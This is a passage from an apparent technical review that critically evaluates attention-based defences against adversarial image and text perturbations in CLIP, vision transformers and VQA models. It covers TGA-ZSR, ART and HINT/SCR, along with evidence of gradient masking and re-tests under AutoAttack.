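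A loss on clean images can help against attacks partly because a model rarely classifies an attacked image correctly if it gets the clean one wrong, so damage from fine-tuning lowers both scores. PMG-AFT's robust accuracy is 70% of its clean accuracy, and TGA-ZSR's is 75%. If TGA-ZSR's ratio were also 70%, its higher clean accuracy would still give it about 39.4% under attack. By this rough calculation, about seven points of its 9.6-point lead over PMG-AFT are associated with preserving more of CLIP's original ability, and fewer than three with better resistance to the attack.

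The constraint may instead weaken PGD as an attack without making the model much harder to fool. This is a real concern because TGA-ZSR has no lead over PMG-AFT under AutoAttack (30.77% against 30.78%), even with loss weights chosen for that test.

Further experiments by Yu and colleagues cast doubt on whether stable attention itself is responsible for the improvement. When they replaced the text-guided maps with Grad-CAM maps, robust accuracy was 29.47%, within 0.02 points of cross-entropy alone. If keeping attention on the object were what mattered, the Grad-CAM maps should have helped at least a little. Text-guided maps differ because they are computed directly from the patch features and the text vector, so keeping them stable on clean images preserves part of the image-text match that zero-shot classification depends on. On this reading, the loss works by helping the model retain that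 match, and the use of a map is almost incidental. A training run that preserved the same amount of feature information in a form other than a map would help test this explanation.

The gain also depends on the distance measure, the values of α and β, and the training data. Replacing the L2 distance with the L1 or cosine distance removed almost all of it. Scale may explain the cosine result. An average difference of 0.1 per pixel over a 224 × 224 map gives an L2 distance of about 22, which adds about 1.1 to the loss at β = 0.05. Cosine distance cannot exceed 2, so it adds at most 0.1 at the same weight. Results also changed sharply with α and β. When Yu and colleagues trained on a subset of ImageNet instead of Tiny-ImageNet, the advantage over PMG-AFT shrank to about one point. The 9.58-point lead alone would therefore give too high an estimate of the method's gain in a new setting.

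### When the frozen model looks in the wrong place

In the extended version, Yu and colleagues report that the original CLIP's attention maps for clean images, which TGA-ZSR uses as targets, sometimes highlight irrelevant parts of the image.

Their remedy, Comp-TGA, combines two maps. One uses the usual text, "This is a photo of a [class]". The other uses "This is not a photo of a [class]" and should pick out the background. Reversing the second map and multiplying it by the first, patch by patch, gives

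$$A_{\text{comp}}(x) = A(x) \odot \left(1 - A_{\text{non}}(x)\right)$$

Suppose two patches both score 0.8 for "bear", but the first scores 0.2 on the "not a bear" map and the second scores 0.7. The combined scores are 0.64 and 0.24, so the second patch, probably background, gets much less weight. The rest of the training stays the same.

Average robust accuracy under PGD-100 rose from 42.09% to 44.46%, with a standard deviation of 0.76 for the new method, while clean accuracy fell from 56.44% to 55.44%. The largest robust gain was on CIFAR-10, from 61.45% to 70.46%, and Food101 had a slight loss. The two prompts differ only by the word "not", so the method relies on CLIP's text encoder to turn the negated prompt into a description of the background. Yu and colleagues support this with example maps of bears, lobsters, eagles and penguins. These examples look convincing, but a higher PGD score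 doesn't confirm that the maps improved on the other images.

### When the attack reaches the text

In zero-shot classification, whoever runs the model writes the class texts, and an attacker may have no access to them. In other uses, such as matching users' search queries to images, an attacker can alter the text as well as the image. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) extend the alignment idea to such attacks in *Attention-Guided Hierarchical Defense for Multimodal Attacks in Vision-Language Models*. They report that attacks on CLIP shift the attention between image and text, as in TGA-ZSR's examples, and distort the self-attention within each encoder.

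Their method, AGH-MAT, has a module for each effect. The first adds an image-to-text attention map, which shows how much each part of the text counts for a given image, and aligns the maps in both directions between attacked and clean inputs. Unlike in TGA-ZSR's refinement loss, the model being trained produces both the attacked and the clean maps, and the original model serves as a separate constraint to preserve generalisation. The second module combines early layers, which encode shapes and positions, with late layers, which encode meaning, into one attention map that stays spatially consistent across layers. Chen and colleagues report better results than earlier defences on 15 datasets, both on the kind of data used for training and zero-shot. The design fills a real gap, because training only on perturbed pixels does not prepare a model for perturbed words. But having two modules and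 two kinds of attack makes it even harder to tell which part accounts for the improvement.

Perturbing only the image can seem to disturb the text side as well. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Cross-Modal Bidirectional Attribution*, found that an image attack shifts their map over the words of the class text, even though no word has changed. Their map for a patch i is

$$A_v(i) = \sum_c w_c \, \lambda_i \, v_{ic}$$

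where v_ic is feature c of the patch's value vector and λ_i measures how closely the patch's key matches the query of the token that becomes the image vector. The factor w_c is a gradient: how much the image-text matching score would change if feature c grew. The map over words works the same way. Its gradients come from a score that depends on the image, so a changed image changes the word map by construction. Feng and colleagues suspect this route themselves. It means that the shift in the word map is weak evidence of any disturbance in the text encoder, whose input the attack leaves untouched.

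The method uses both maps in adversarial prompt tuning, which freezes CLIP and trains only a few extra vectors inserted into its encoders. An L2 loss aligns the image maps of clean and attacked inputs, and a KL loss aligns the word maps. After tuning on ImageNet with 16 images per class, average robust accuracy over 11 datasets was 24.69%, compared with 24.23% for the best earlier prompt-tuning method. The gain was larger when the model was tuned on half of a dataset's classes and tested on the rest, with 25.44% compared with 21.86%.

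Their ablation on those unseen classes gave a similar result to the one for TGA-ZSR. Training on attacked images alone gave 20.25%. Adding cross-entropy on clean images raised this to 23.38%, then aligning the image maps raised it to 24.17%, and aligning the word maps raised it to 25.44%. The clean-image loss contributed 3.1 points of the 5.2-point gain, and the two alignment losses contributed 2.1.

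### Penalising sensitivity without attacked images

All these methods need an attack in the training loop, which is why they take so much compute. *ART* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) avoids the attack by penalising how much any small change in an attention layer's input could change its output, rather than comparing two attention maps.

Let Z be the output of a self-attention layer and X its input, both with one row per token. The method computes a bound 𝒜 on every partial derivative:

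$$\left| \frac{\partial Z_{if}}{\partial X_{jg}} \right| \le \mathcal{A}_{ifjg}$$

The indices mean that feature f of output token i responds to feature g of input token j. The bound covers both effects an input can have: changing the value vector that the layer passes on and changing the attention weights. Bouri and colleagues compute the bound by replacing each number with an interval of possible values and carrying the intervals through the queries, keys, softmax and values.

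The bound limits the damage from any perturbation δ, because no output can move by more than the sum of 𝒜 times |δ| over all inputs. If an output depends on two inputs with bounds of 3 and 0.5, and each input moves by 0.01, the output moves by at most 0.035. The training loss adds up all the bounds in all the layers:

$$L = (1-\lambda) \, L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{i,f,j,g} \mathcal{A}_{ifjg}$$

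The loss has no target map, so it doesn't favour attention to the evidence region over attention to the background, as long as the output changes little.

The method adds little training time. On IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, an epoch took 4.52 minutes, compared with 4.48 for ordinary training and 45.56 for PGD-based training. On images, it took 1.25 times as long as ordinary training. Bouri and colleagues call the method multimodal because it works on both text models and image models. They tested each kind separately on classification and left models that combine text and images to future work.

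The gains on text are large. A BERT language model with ordinary training kept 5.8% accuracy on IMDB under BERT-Attack and 5.3% under TextBugger, two attacks that alter words in a review. With ART, it kept 72.9% and 78.3%. Neither attack uses the model's gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gains.

The image results need more caution. These are the figures for a small vision transformer with a budget of 8/255, where FGSM is an attack that takes a single step along the sign of the gradient:

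| Dataset and training | Clean | FGSM | 2-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 87.09% | 45.56% | 22.35% |
| CIFAR-10, ART | 85.13% | 51.16% | 48.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 63.52% | 19.82% | 7.01% |
| CIFAR-100, ART | 62.22% | 25.45% | 26.26% |

The 48.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10 was measured against only two steps of PGD, an attack so weak that a model with no defence still gets 22.35%. Adversarial training achieved 46% to 47% in the tests by Mądry and by Athalye and their colleagues, but against much stronger attacks, so the 48.28% doesn't show that similar robustness is possible with far less computation.

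On CIFAR-100, the two-step attack does far more damage than the single-step attack to the ordinary model, as it should, but slightly less to ART. This is a warning sign, because Athalye and colleagues list a one-step attack that beats an iterative one among the symptoms of masked gradients. Bouri and colleagues expected their method to help most against single-step attacks, since it limits the response to small changes. But on CIFAR-10, its lead over the best competing method was 0.58 points under single-step FGSM and 18.75 under two-step PGD.

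In one layer of a vision transformer, the summed bound fell from 833.38 to 0.0408. If the sum of all possible responses is that small, the layer's attention output hardly depends on the image any more. A transformer can still classify because each layer also passes its input forward unchanged, around the attention operation. But a perturbation can travel by the same path, which the penalty doesn't cover.

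## Does the robustness survive stronger attacks?

TGA-ZSR's lead of almost ten points over PMG-AFT rests on one attack, PGD with 100 steps and a budget of 1/255. Yu and colleagues also ran the standard version of AutoAttack at the same budget, and nearly all of the lead disappeared. These are average accuracies over the same 16 datasets:

| Model | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
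| Original CLIP | 4.90% | 0.09% | −4.81 |
| Plain adversarial fine-tuning | 28.83% | 28.28% | −0.55 |
| TeCoA | 28.06% | 26.55% | −1.51 |
| FARE | 18.25% | 19.78% | +1.53 |
| PMG-AFT | 32.51% | 30.78% | −1.73 |
| TGA-ZSR | 42.09% | 30.86% | −11.23 |

Plain adversarial fine-tuning here means training CLIP on attacked images using only its own contrastive loss. TGA-ZSR's overall average is 0.08 points higher than PMG-AFT's, but that lead comes from Tiny-ImageNet, the training dataset. On the other 15 datasets, PMG-AFT averages 29.9% and TGA-ZSR 29.6%. In the extended version of the work, TGA-ZSR's overall average is 30.77%, just below PMG-AFT's. Yu and colleagues concede that their improvement against AutoAttack is limited.

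In the FARE row, accuracy is higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, which is odd because AutoAttack is the stronger attack and should reduce accuracy at least as much at the same budget. The two columns may therefore not come from exactly the same models or settings, and for TGA-ZSR they certainly don't.

### Two models under one name

Yu and colleagues cut β, the weight on the clean-image constraint, from 0.05 to 0.009 for the AutoAttack runs. The scores of 42.09% under PGD and 30.86% under AutoAttack therefore come from different models, and Yu and colleagues give no AutoAttack score for the β = 0.05 model.

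Judging from their other experiments, my guess is that nearly all of the eleven-point fall comes from using a different model. Under PGD-100, a model with β at 0 scored 31.71% and one with β at 0.03 scored 31.58%, so a model with β at 0.009 would probably score about the same. AutoAttack would then have lowered its score by only about one point, similar to the drop for PMG-AFT.

That is reassuring about the low-β model, but not about the one with the headline result. The most likely reason for lowering β is that the higher value did no better under AutoAttack. If the original model had stayed close to 42%, it would have been the obvious one to report. So the ten-point gain from the clean-image constraint may exist only under weaker attacks.

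### Is it gradient masking?

A large gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack is a common sign of gradient masking, because AutoAttack can find adversarial examples even where misleading gradients cause PGD to fail. Some details of the TGA-ZSR results also suggest gradient masking.

The PGD test takes 100 steps, but it searches coarsely because its step size is 1/255, the same as the whole budget. If the attack starts from the clean image, it can try only three changes to each pixel value (−1/255, 0 and +1/255) and may bounce between them without settling. AutoAttack's versions of PGD shorten the step when progress stalls. A coarse attack overestimates the robustness of any model, but the error is largest for a model whose gradient changes direction over short distances.

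TGA-ZSR's advantage over PMG-AFT seems to reverse when the attacker has a larger budget. Yu and colleagues report average accuracy of 20.45% for TGA-ZSR and 19.27% for PMG-AFT across budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. If the figures at 1/255 are those in the table above, the two larger budgets must average about 9.6% for TGA-ZSR and 12.7% for PMG-AFT. Part of this gap comes from PCAM, a medical dataset with only two classes, but without it the averages are still 9.9% and 11.3%. Both models were trained at 1/255, so the mismatch between training and test budgets doesn't explain why TGA-ZSR loses so much more accuracy.

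The results are also suspiciously sensitive to the loss weights. Raising α, the weight on the attention refinement loss, from 0.08 to 0.09 lowers accuracy under PGD-100 from 41.96% to 32.31%, but clean accuracy only from 56.48% to 54.63%. On Tiny-ImageNet alone, robust accuracy falls by more than 15 points and clean accuracy by less than one. Such a small change in a loss weight should change robustness only slightly, so the drop looks more like a failure of PGD on the model trained with α = 0.08 than a real difference in robustness.

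The same comparison also weakens the explanation that TGA-ZSR is more robust because it preserves more of CLIP's clean accuracy. With α at 0.09, TGA-ZSR's clean accuracy is still eight points higher than PMG-AFT's, but its robust accuracy is slightly lower (32.31% against 32.51%).

None of this proves gradient masking. No published test runs both attacks on the same TGA-ZSR model, and a coarse PGD attack can fail even when the gradient is informative. Yu and colleagues also report evidence against gradient masking. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, a model with β at 0.05 kept 40.50% accuracy, compared with 31.07% for PMG-AFT. The attack doesn't use cross-entropy loss, so the flat loss of an overconfident model is unlikely to explain the 42.09%.

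The Carlini-Wagner attack still follows gradients, though, and it was not very strong here. It left the undefended CLIP with 3.64% accuracy, whereas AutoAttack left it with 0.09%. Carlini-Wagner also did far more damage on the two datasets with the most classes. TGA-ZSR's lead over PMG-AFT fell from 7.3 points under PGD to 0.9 on ImageNet, and from 11.0 to 2.0 on SUN397, a set of scenes in 397 classes. The true robust accuracy of the headline model at 1/255 is unknown, but probably much closer to 31% than to 42%.

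### A re-test by the designers of a rival method

In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026), another group, Cui, Guan and Zhang, retrained TGA-ZSR and its competitors and attacked them all in the same way. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet instead of Tiny-ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet and 15 other datasets. They ran two of AutoAttack's four attacks for 20 steps each. Both are versions of PGD that adapt their step size. An image counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly when clean and under both attacks. They trained a separate model for each attack budget, using the same budget in training and testing. Their own method, TRAG, penalises changes in the image vector, most heavily in directions that matter to CLIP's text encoder.

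| Robust accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 38.43% | 26.33% | 18.87% | 13.95% |
| PMG-AFT | 42.72% | 31.99% | 22.63% | 17.59% |
| FARE | 38.66% | 29.34% | 22.80% | 17.88% |
| TGA-ZSR | 37.66% | 29.32% | 23.16% | 18.71% |
| AGFT | 43.18% | 33.60% | 26.55% | 21.41% |
| TRAG | 44.39% | 35.09% | 28.12% | 22.18% |

TGA-ZSR originally led by almost ten points at a budget of 1/255, but under these attacks it comes last there, five points behind PMG-AFT and slightly behind TeCoA, which has no attention loss. At 4/255, it leads PMG-AFT by about one point and TeCoA by about five. So whether the attention losses help against these attacks depends on the budget, and the gain is never close to the one originally reported.

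TGA-ZSR does much better on its training dataset, ImageNet, than elsewhere. At 1/255, it has 49.65% robust accuracy on ImageNet, ten points more than TeCoA and four more than PMG-AFT. On the other 15 datasets, it averages 36.9%, compared with 38.4% for TeCoA and 42.5% for PMG-AFT. The attention losses may explain this. They compare maps only for the correct class of each training image, so they protect the match between images and the names of the training classes but don't involve classes that appear only in the test.

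A measurement by Cui and colleagues supports that explanation. They compared each fine-tuned model's image vectors with those of the original CLIP, using the squared distance between vectors of length one, which is 0 for identical vectors and 2 for vectors at right angles. On clean images from the 15 other datasets, the distance was 0.16 for FARE, 0.35 for PMG-AFT and 0.44 for TeCoA. It was 0.66 for TGA-ZSR, the largest of all the methods, even though two of TGA-ZSR's loss terms use the original model as their target. TGA-ZSR's class probabilities had also drifted about as far from the original CLIP's as TeCoA's had. In this setting, keeping the attention maps stable did little to preserve the general match between images and texts.

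The ranking also changes with the image encoder. With ViT-B/16, which cuts the image into smaller patches, TGA-ZSR reaches 33.02% at a budget of 2/255, a little ahead of PMG-AFT (31.21%) and TeCoA (30.18%). With the larger ViT-L/14, it reaches 40.34%, level with TeCoA (39.99%) and three points behind PMG-AFT (43.40%). When trained on image-caption pairs instead of labelled images, TGA-ZSR is ahead of TeCoA on CLIP but five points behind PMG-AFT, while on CoCa, another vision-language model, it is two points ahead of PMG-AFT.

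Cui and colleagues then put the ViT-L/14 encoders into LLaVA, without training LLaVA further, and attacked the combined model with a budget of 2/255 on 500 examples per task. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean (CIDEr) | Captions, attacked (CIDEr) | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 101.9 | 40.4 | 65.6% | 40.9% |
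| PMG-AFT | 93.1 | 35.8 | 62.8% | 39.1% |
| FARE | 115.7 | 70.1 | 67.9% | 50.7% |
| TGA-ZSR | 100.1 | 42.1 | 63.1% | 41.5% |
| TRAG | 116.2 | 73.5 | 69.3% | 51.1% |

TGA-ZSR's encoder performs about as well as TeCoA's and far worse than FARE's. LLaVA takes in the full features of each patch, which are 1,024 numbers, but TGA-ZSR constrains only one combination of those numbers, the patch's similarity to a class name, which LLaVA doesn't use. FARE trains the encoder to keep the whole image vector in place, which seems to protect much more of the information a language model uses.

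The re-test is better evidence than the original comparison, but a test by someone with no method of their own would be better still. Cui and colleagues have an interest in the outcome, since their method, TRAG, comes first at every budget, and the runner-up, AGFT, is an earlier method by the same three researchers and a fourth. They trained each competitor by its published recipe, but the designers of TGA-ZSR had chosen its loss weights for Tiny-ImageNet, not ImageNet. This may have been a handicap, because changing α by 0.01 can lower its score by ten points. The published recipe also gives two different values for β. On the other hand, PMG-AFT faced the same change of training data and did well. Chance does not explain the results either, because the averages for TGA-ZSR, TeCoA and PMG-AFT varied by only a few hundredths of a point over five training runs at 2/255. The re-test also left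 out AutoAttack's gradient-free attack, so it may overestimate the robustness of any model that masks its gradients.

### The precedent of adversarial logit pairing

An earlier defence built on the same principle failed when others tested it. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) introduced the pairing of clean and attacked class scores in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They reported that it raised ImageNet accuracy under a PGD attack from 1.5% to 27.9%, then the best result for a defence at that scale. Within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) reduced a trained model's accuracy to 0.6% under the same rules for the attacker, as they reported in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*.

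They only had to run PGD for many more steps. When they plotted the loss around individual images, they found that logit pairing had lowered the loss near each image but made the loss surface bumpier, so PGD got stuck unless it ran for long enough.

A pairing loss can produce this outcome because it is computed only on the attacked images that the training attack finds. The loss falls if the model's output stays the same throughout the permitted range, but it also falls if the training attack finds only harmless points and misses damaging ones in that range. Gradient descent on the loss does not favor the first solution, and the second may be easier to reach when the training attack takes only a few steps.

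An attention loss on attacked images carries the same risk. Goodman and colleagues added their map term to logit pairing itself, and TGA-ZSR generates its attacked training images with only two PGD steps. The precedent shows that a smaller difference between clean and attacked outputs, whether attention maps or class scores, is very weak evidence of robustness when measured with the attack used in training. It does not show that TGA-ZSR fails in the same way. TGA-ZSR's target comes from a frozen model rather than from a second output of the network being trained, and the models tested with AutoAttack kept about 30% accuracy, not 0.6%.

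### Subtracting attention instead of training it

Another approach changes the attention calculation itself. Tian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, suspected that words such as "the", "of" and "with" make models easier to attack. These words carry little meaning, so an attacked image might be easier to match to them than to a word like "dog". The paper's method, Function-word De-Attention, works on fusion models, in which words attend to image patches through cross-attention.

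The model first computes the ordinary cross-attention output. In parallel, it encodes the text again with everything except the function words masked, and computes what those words alone would take from the image. It does this in two ways, applying the softmax once across the image tokens and once across the text tokens. Each result is subtracted from the ordinary output, and the smaller of the two differences is kept:

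$$\hat{O} = \min\left(O - G(F_t),\; O - G(F_v)\right)$$

O is the ordinary output, F_t and F_v are the two function-word outputs, and the gate G sets the strength of the subtraction. If one number in O is 0.8 and the function words contribute 0.3 and 0.1, the differences are 0.5 and 0.7, and the model passes on 0.5. The main version does this in half of the heads in the first one or two fusion layers. Training needs no attacked images or attention loss, and the method barely affects performance on clean inputs.

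Tian and colleagues tested three models, ALBEF, TCL and BLIP, on finding the right image for a caption and the right caption for an image. In a targeted attack, the attacker alters an image so that the model matches it to a particular wrong caption. On BLIP, with an attack budget of 4/255, the method cut the success rate of AutoAttack's version of PGD from 86.39% to 28.37% when the model searched for images.

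The researchers also built an adaptive attack, which masks the function words while it computes the perturbation and so avoids relying on the part of the signal that the model subtracts. It succeeded far more often against the defended BLIP, 60.64% of the time. What matters to a defender is the attack that works best on each model, so the next table gives the highest success rate among the three attacks in the study, at 4/255:

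| Model and search | No defence | With De-Attention |
|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, finding images | 80.92% | 75.80% |
| ALBEF, finding captions | 77.14% | 71.00% |
| TCL, finding images | 81.63% | 86.24% |
| TCL, finding captions | 78.36% | 77.80% |
| BLIP, finding images | 86.39% | 60.64% |
| BLIP, finding captions | 86.08% | 55.50% |

BLIP clearly benefits, ALBEF gains a little, and TCL gains almost nothing. Under the adaptive attack, TCL does worse with the defence than without it, as the attack's success rate rises from 81.63% to 86.24% when searching for images and from 73.10% to 77.80% when searching for captions. Tian and colleagues report an average relative reduction of 13.55% for TCL at this budget, but that average covers all three attacks and is positive only because the method does well against the two that aren't adapted to it.

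Averaging also affected which version of the method they preferred. In one experiment on ALBEF, they put the subtraction in the text encoder instead of the fusion layers. They ranked this version last because its average was slightly worse than with no defence. Yet the strongest of the three attacks succeeded against it only 24.70% of the time at 4/255, compared with 73.12% for the version they chose. The rejected version may be more robust, or an attack designed for the fusion layers may work poorly against it. Only an attack designed for the text-encoder version could settle that.

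The results on the undefended ALBEF raise a question about the original idea. At a budget of 2/255, AutoAttack's PGD succeeded 14.68% of the time in image retrieval, and the same attack with function words masked succeeded 65.88% of the time. If function words were the attacker's easiest route, masking them should have weakened the attack. It did on BLIP, but on ALBEF masking made the attack more than four times as successful. This also means the unmasked attack was a poor test of ALBEF.

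Against untargeted attacks, which only need to make the model wrong, Tian and colleagues tested the method only in combination with TeCoA or FARE. The extra benefit was small. On ALBEF, adding the method raised the average relative reduction in attack success from 0.47% to 1.31% with TeCoA, and from 13.09% to 13.46% with FARE. On BLIP, the gains were about four percentage points, but PGD at 4/255 still succeeded at least about 90% of the time. In visual grounding, where the model marks the object that a phrase describes, the method removed over 90% of successful targeted attacks, but those attacks had succeeded at most 12% of the time without any defence.

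### Does training on human attention help without attacks?

Training on human attention might raise robustness even without adversarial examples, if relying on the right features makes a model harder to fool. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Alignment* on image classifiers that take no text. They used the neural harmonizer, an earlier training method whose loss uses the classifier's gradients to map how strongly each pixel affects the output. The loss compares this map, at several levels of detail, with a map of the regions that people found useful for recognising the object. The human maps covered nearly 200,000 ImageNet images and tended to mark animals' faces and the wheels of cars.

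Linsley and colleagues measured robustness by perturbation tolerance, the size of the smallest perturbation that changed the model's answer, averaged over 1,000 images. They measured size as ℓ2 distance, which captures the overall size of a change. They report that the harmonizer significantly raised tolerance compared with ordinary training. A ResNet-50 trained with the harmonizer had a tolerance of 14.69. One trained on adversarial examples reached 23.95, but was 14 points less accurate on ImageNet. The harmonizer also changed which parts of an image successful attacks altered. In a picture of a monkey, for example, attacks that fooled a harmonized model tended to distort the monkey's face, where a person might notice the change.

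This is some of the most direct evidence that human attention can help against pixel attacks, but the attack was weak. It used three steps of PGD and searched for the smallest budget at which they succeeded. A better attack would find smaller perturbations, so all the tolerances are overestimates, possibly by different amounts. The harmonizer also trains the gradients that PGD follows. If it makes them concentrate on an animal's face when a small change to the background would work as well, PGD will miss the easier attack. Linsley and colleagues found a similar pattern with the Carlini-Wagner attack in a very small experiment, but a gradient-free attack would be a more useful check.

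Their survey of 283 other classifiers is another reason to treat human-like maps and robustness as separate properties. More accurate models tended to tolerate larger perturbations (a rank correlation of 0.70), but the attacks that fooled them overlapped less with the regions people use (−0.53). The most accurate model was about as tolerant as the adversarially trained ResNet-50s, although successful attacks on it tended to avoid those regions.

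### What a convincing test must contain

The most basic requirement is to run every attack on the same trained model. Researchers should fix the loss weights before the final test, using data that the test doesn't include. Competing methods need the same training data and tuning effort. Averages should leave out the training dataset, because a method that does well there may do badly on other datasets.

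The attacks should include full AutoAttack and a long run of PGD with several random starting points and a step size well below the perturbation budget. An image should count as correct only if the model's answer is correct under every attack, because an average over attacks can improve when a defence stops the weak attacks but not the strongest, as happened with TCL.

Gradient masking needs separate checks. One is to create adversarial images using a different model, such as TeCoA, and test them on the defended model. If they fool it more often than images created directly against it, its gradients are keeping the direct attack from finding adversarial examples. Another check is to increase the perturbation budget step by step. Accuracy should fall steadily and reach zero once the attacker can change the image without limit.

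Attacks aimed at a model's attention already exist, and a defence based on attention should face one designed against it. For TGA-ZSR, the most informative adaptive attack would look for a perturbation that changes the label while leaving the map where it was:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L_{\text{CE}}(x+\delta, y) - \mu \, \| A(x+\delta) - A(x) \|_2$$

L_CE is the classification loss for the correct label y, A is the text-guided map, and μ sets how strongly the attacker avoids disturbing the map. When μ is zero, this is an ordinary attack. If the attack still succeeds when μ is large, the model can be wrong while its map stays on the dog, so a stable map does not protect the model by itself. If the attack's success rate falls sharply as μ grows, and gradient-free attacks with the same goal also fail, the link between stable attention and correct answers is real.

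Running full AutoAttack on the TGA-ZSR model with β at 0.05 would resolve much of the uncertainty about the headline result. The code is public, and retraining the model takes less than half a day on one graphics card.

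## Do the gains come from looking at the right part of the image?

Researchers used attention losses to stop question-answering models from guessing before they used them to protect CLIP from altered pixels. The images in the earlier work are ordinary photographs, and only the answer statistics change between training and test. In 2020, a re-test of the early results, which had looked very good, got the same gains with deliberately wrong target maps.

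### Answering without looking

Models for visual question answering (VQA) usually pick an answer from a fixed list of a thousand or more. People wrote the questions in the standard datasets, and their habits made some answers easy to guess from the wording. About 40% of the questions that begin "what sport" have the answer "tennis", so a model can do fairly well on them using those two words alone.

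An ordinary test cannot expose this shortcut, because its questions have the same patterns as the training questions. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) therefore rearranged the data into a new benchmark, VQA-CP ("changing priors"). They grouped the questions by their opening words and correct answer, then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. For example, "what color" questions with the answer "white", whether about dogs or plates, might all be in training, while those with the answer "black" are all in the test. In the first version of the benchmark, the most common answer to "what sport" was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The kinds of photograph stayed the same, and nearly all the words in the test questions also occurred in training.

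Every model tested did much worse. On the version built from the VQA v2 dataset, a question-only model fell from 43.0% to 16.0%, and the winner of the 2016 VQA competition fell from 59.7% to 36.3%.

### What HINT and SCR train

HINT and SCR, both from 2019, are meant to prevent the guessing by making the answer depend on the objects that people find important. Both start from UpDn, a trained model in which an object detector supplies several dozen objects, as in LXMERT. The question determines an attention weight for each object, and the last layers combine the weighted sum of the objects with the question to score every possible answer.

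In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) first tried training those attention weights and got 39.4% on VQA-CP, about the same as UpDn without this training (39.5%). The model's last layers come after the weights and can ignore the image however well the weights fit. To test how well the weights reflect each object's effect on the answer, they hid one object at a time and recorded the change in the answer's score. The ranking of objects by this change correlated at only 0.10 with the ranking by attention weights, compared with 0.48 for a ranking by gradients.

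So HINT trains the gradients. The importance of object r is the gradient of the correct answer's score o with respect to the object's features, summed over the features:

$$\alpha_r = \sum_i \frac{\partial o}{\partial P_i^r}$$

The target comes from an experiment in which people saw a blurred photograph and sharpened the parts they needed to answer the question. These maps exist for about 6% of the VQA data. An object's human score is the average attention inside its box divided by the sum of the averages inside and outside. HINT then looks for pairs of objects that the model ranks in the opposite order from people, and adds up the differences:

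$$L_{\text{HINT}} = \sum_{(r',r)\,\text{misranked}} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r| + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

Suppose the question is "What is the man eating?" and the human scores are 0.9 for a banana, 0.4 for the man's hand and 0.2 for a poster. The model's gradients, in the same order, are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The model wrongly ranks the hand above the banana by 0.4 and the poster above the banana by 0.2, so the ranking part of the loss is the sum, 0.6. Training on this loss requires the gradient of a gradient and affects all the layers that lead to the answer, including the last ones.

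SCR, short for self-critical reasoning, asks for less. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, pick a set I of six objects that probably includes the important one. With S(a, v) for the gradient of answer a's probability with respect to object v, summed over its features, their first loss is

$$L_{\text{infl}} = \min_{v_i \in I} \sum_{v_j \notin I} \max\left(S(a_{\text{gt}}, v_j) - S(a_{\text{gt}}, v_i),\, 0\right)$$

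where a_gt is the correct answer. The loss is zero as soon as one object in the set outranks every object outside it. If the set in the example were the banana and the hand, the loss would already be zero, because the hand outranks the poster.

A second loss deals with wrong answers that the model prefers to the right one. UpDn may answer "hot dog" because of the banana, as hot dogs are more common in training. For up to five such answers, SCR penalises the amount by which the wrong answer is more sensitive than the correct one to the key object v*:

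$$L_{\text{crit}} = \sum_{a} w(a)\left(S(a, v^*) - S(a_{\text{gt}}, v^*)\right)$$

The weight w(a) is smaller for near-synonyms of the correct answer, such as "cattle" for "cow".

HINT reached 46.7% on VQA-CP using human attention maps. SCR reached 49.2% with the same maps and 49.5% with objects taken from people's written explanations of their answers. SCR still reached 48.5% when Wu and Mooney took the six objects from the nouns in the question and answer, without any human explanation, even though those sets contained only a little over half of the objects in the human-based sets. This was an early hint that the gains might not come from looking at the right part of the image.

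### The same gain from wrong maps

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) trained both methods on control targets, which are deliberately wrong target maps. If a gain comes from looking at the right object, it should vanish when the target marks the wrong one. They made inverted maps by replacing each human score s with 1 − s, and random maps by drawing each object's score between 0 and 1. They used human attention maps for HINT and written explanations for SCR, and averaged every result over five runs.

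| Method and target | VQA-CP, training set | VQA-CP, test set | VQA v2, validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, no attention loss | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, inverted | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, random | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| SCR, human | 75.9% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
| SCR, inverted | 75.7% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
| SCR, random | 70.0% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
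| Penalty on all answers, no maps | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

The model gains eight or nine points whichever target it gets. Even when the random scores change in every pass through the data, leaving no consistent map to learn, HINT reaches 48.1% and SCR reaches 49.2%. Statistical tests found no significant difference between the versions of either method, but all of them differed clearly from UpDn.

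Shrestha and colleagues propose that the gains come from regularisation, meaning anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. In their account, any extra loss disturbs the trained model and weakens its preference for common training answers, which helps on VQA-CP because those answers are usually wrong in the test set. The other columns of the table fit this explanation. With HINT and SCR, accuracy falls by eight to fourteen points on the training set and by three to five points on VQA v2, where the usual answers stay correct. If the models had learned to use the image, they should not need to get worse at their training questions.

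They then tried to get the same effect without maps, by adding a penalty that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, including the correct one:

$$L = \text{BCE}(P, A_{\text{gt}}) + \lambda\, \text{BCE}(P, 0)$$

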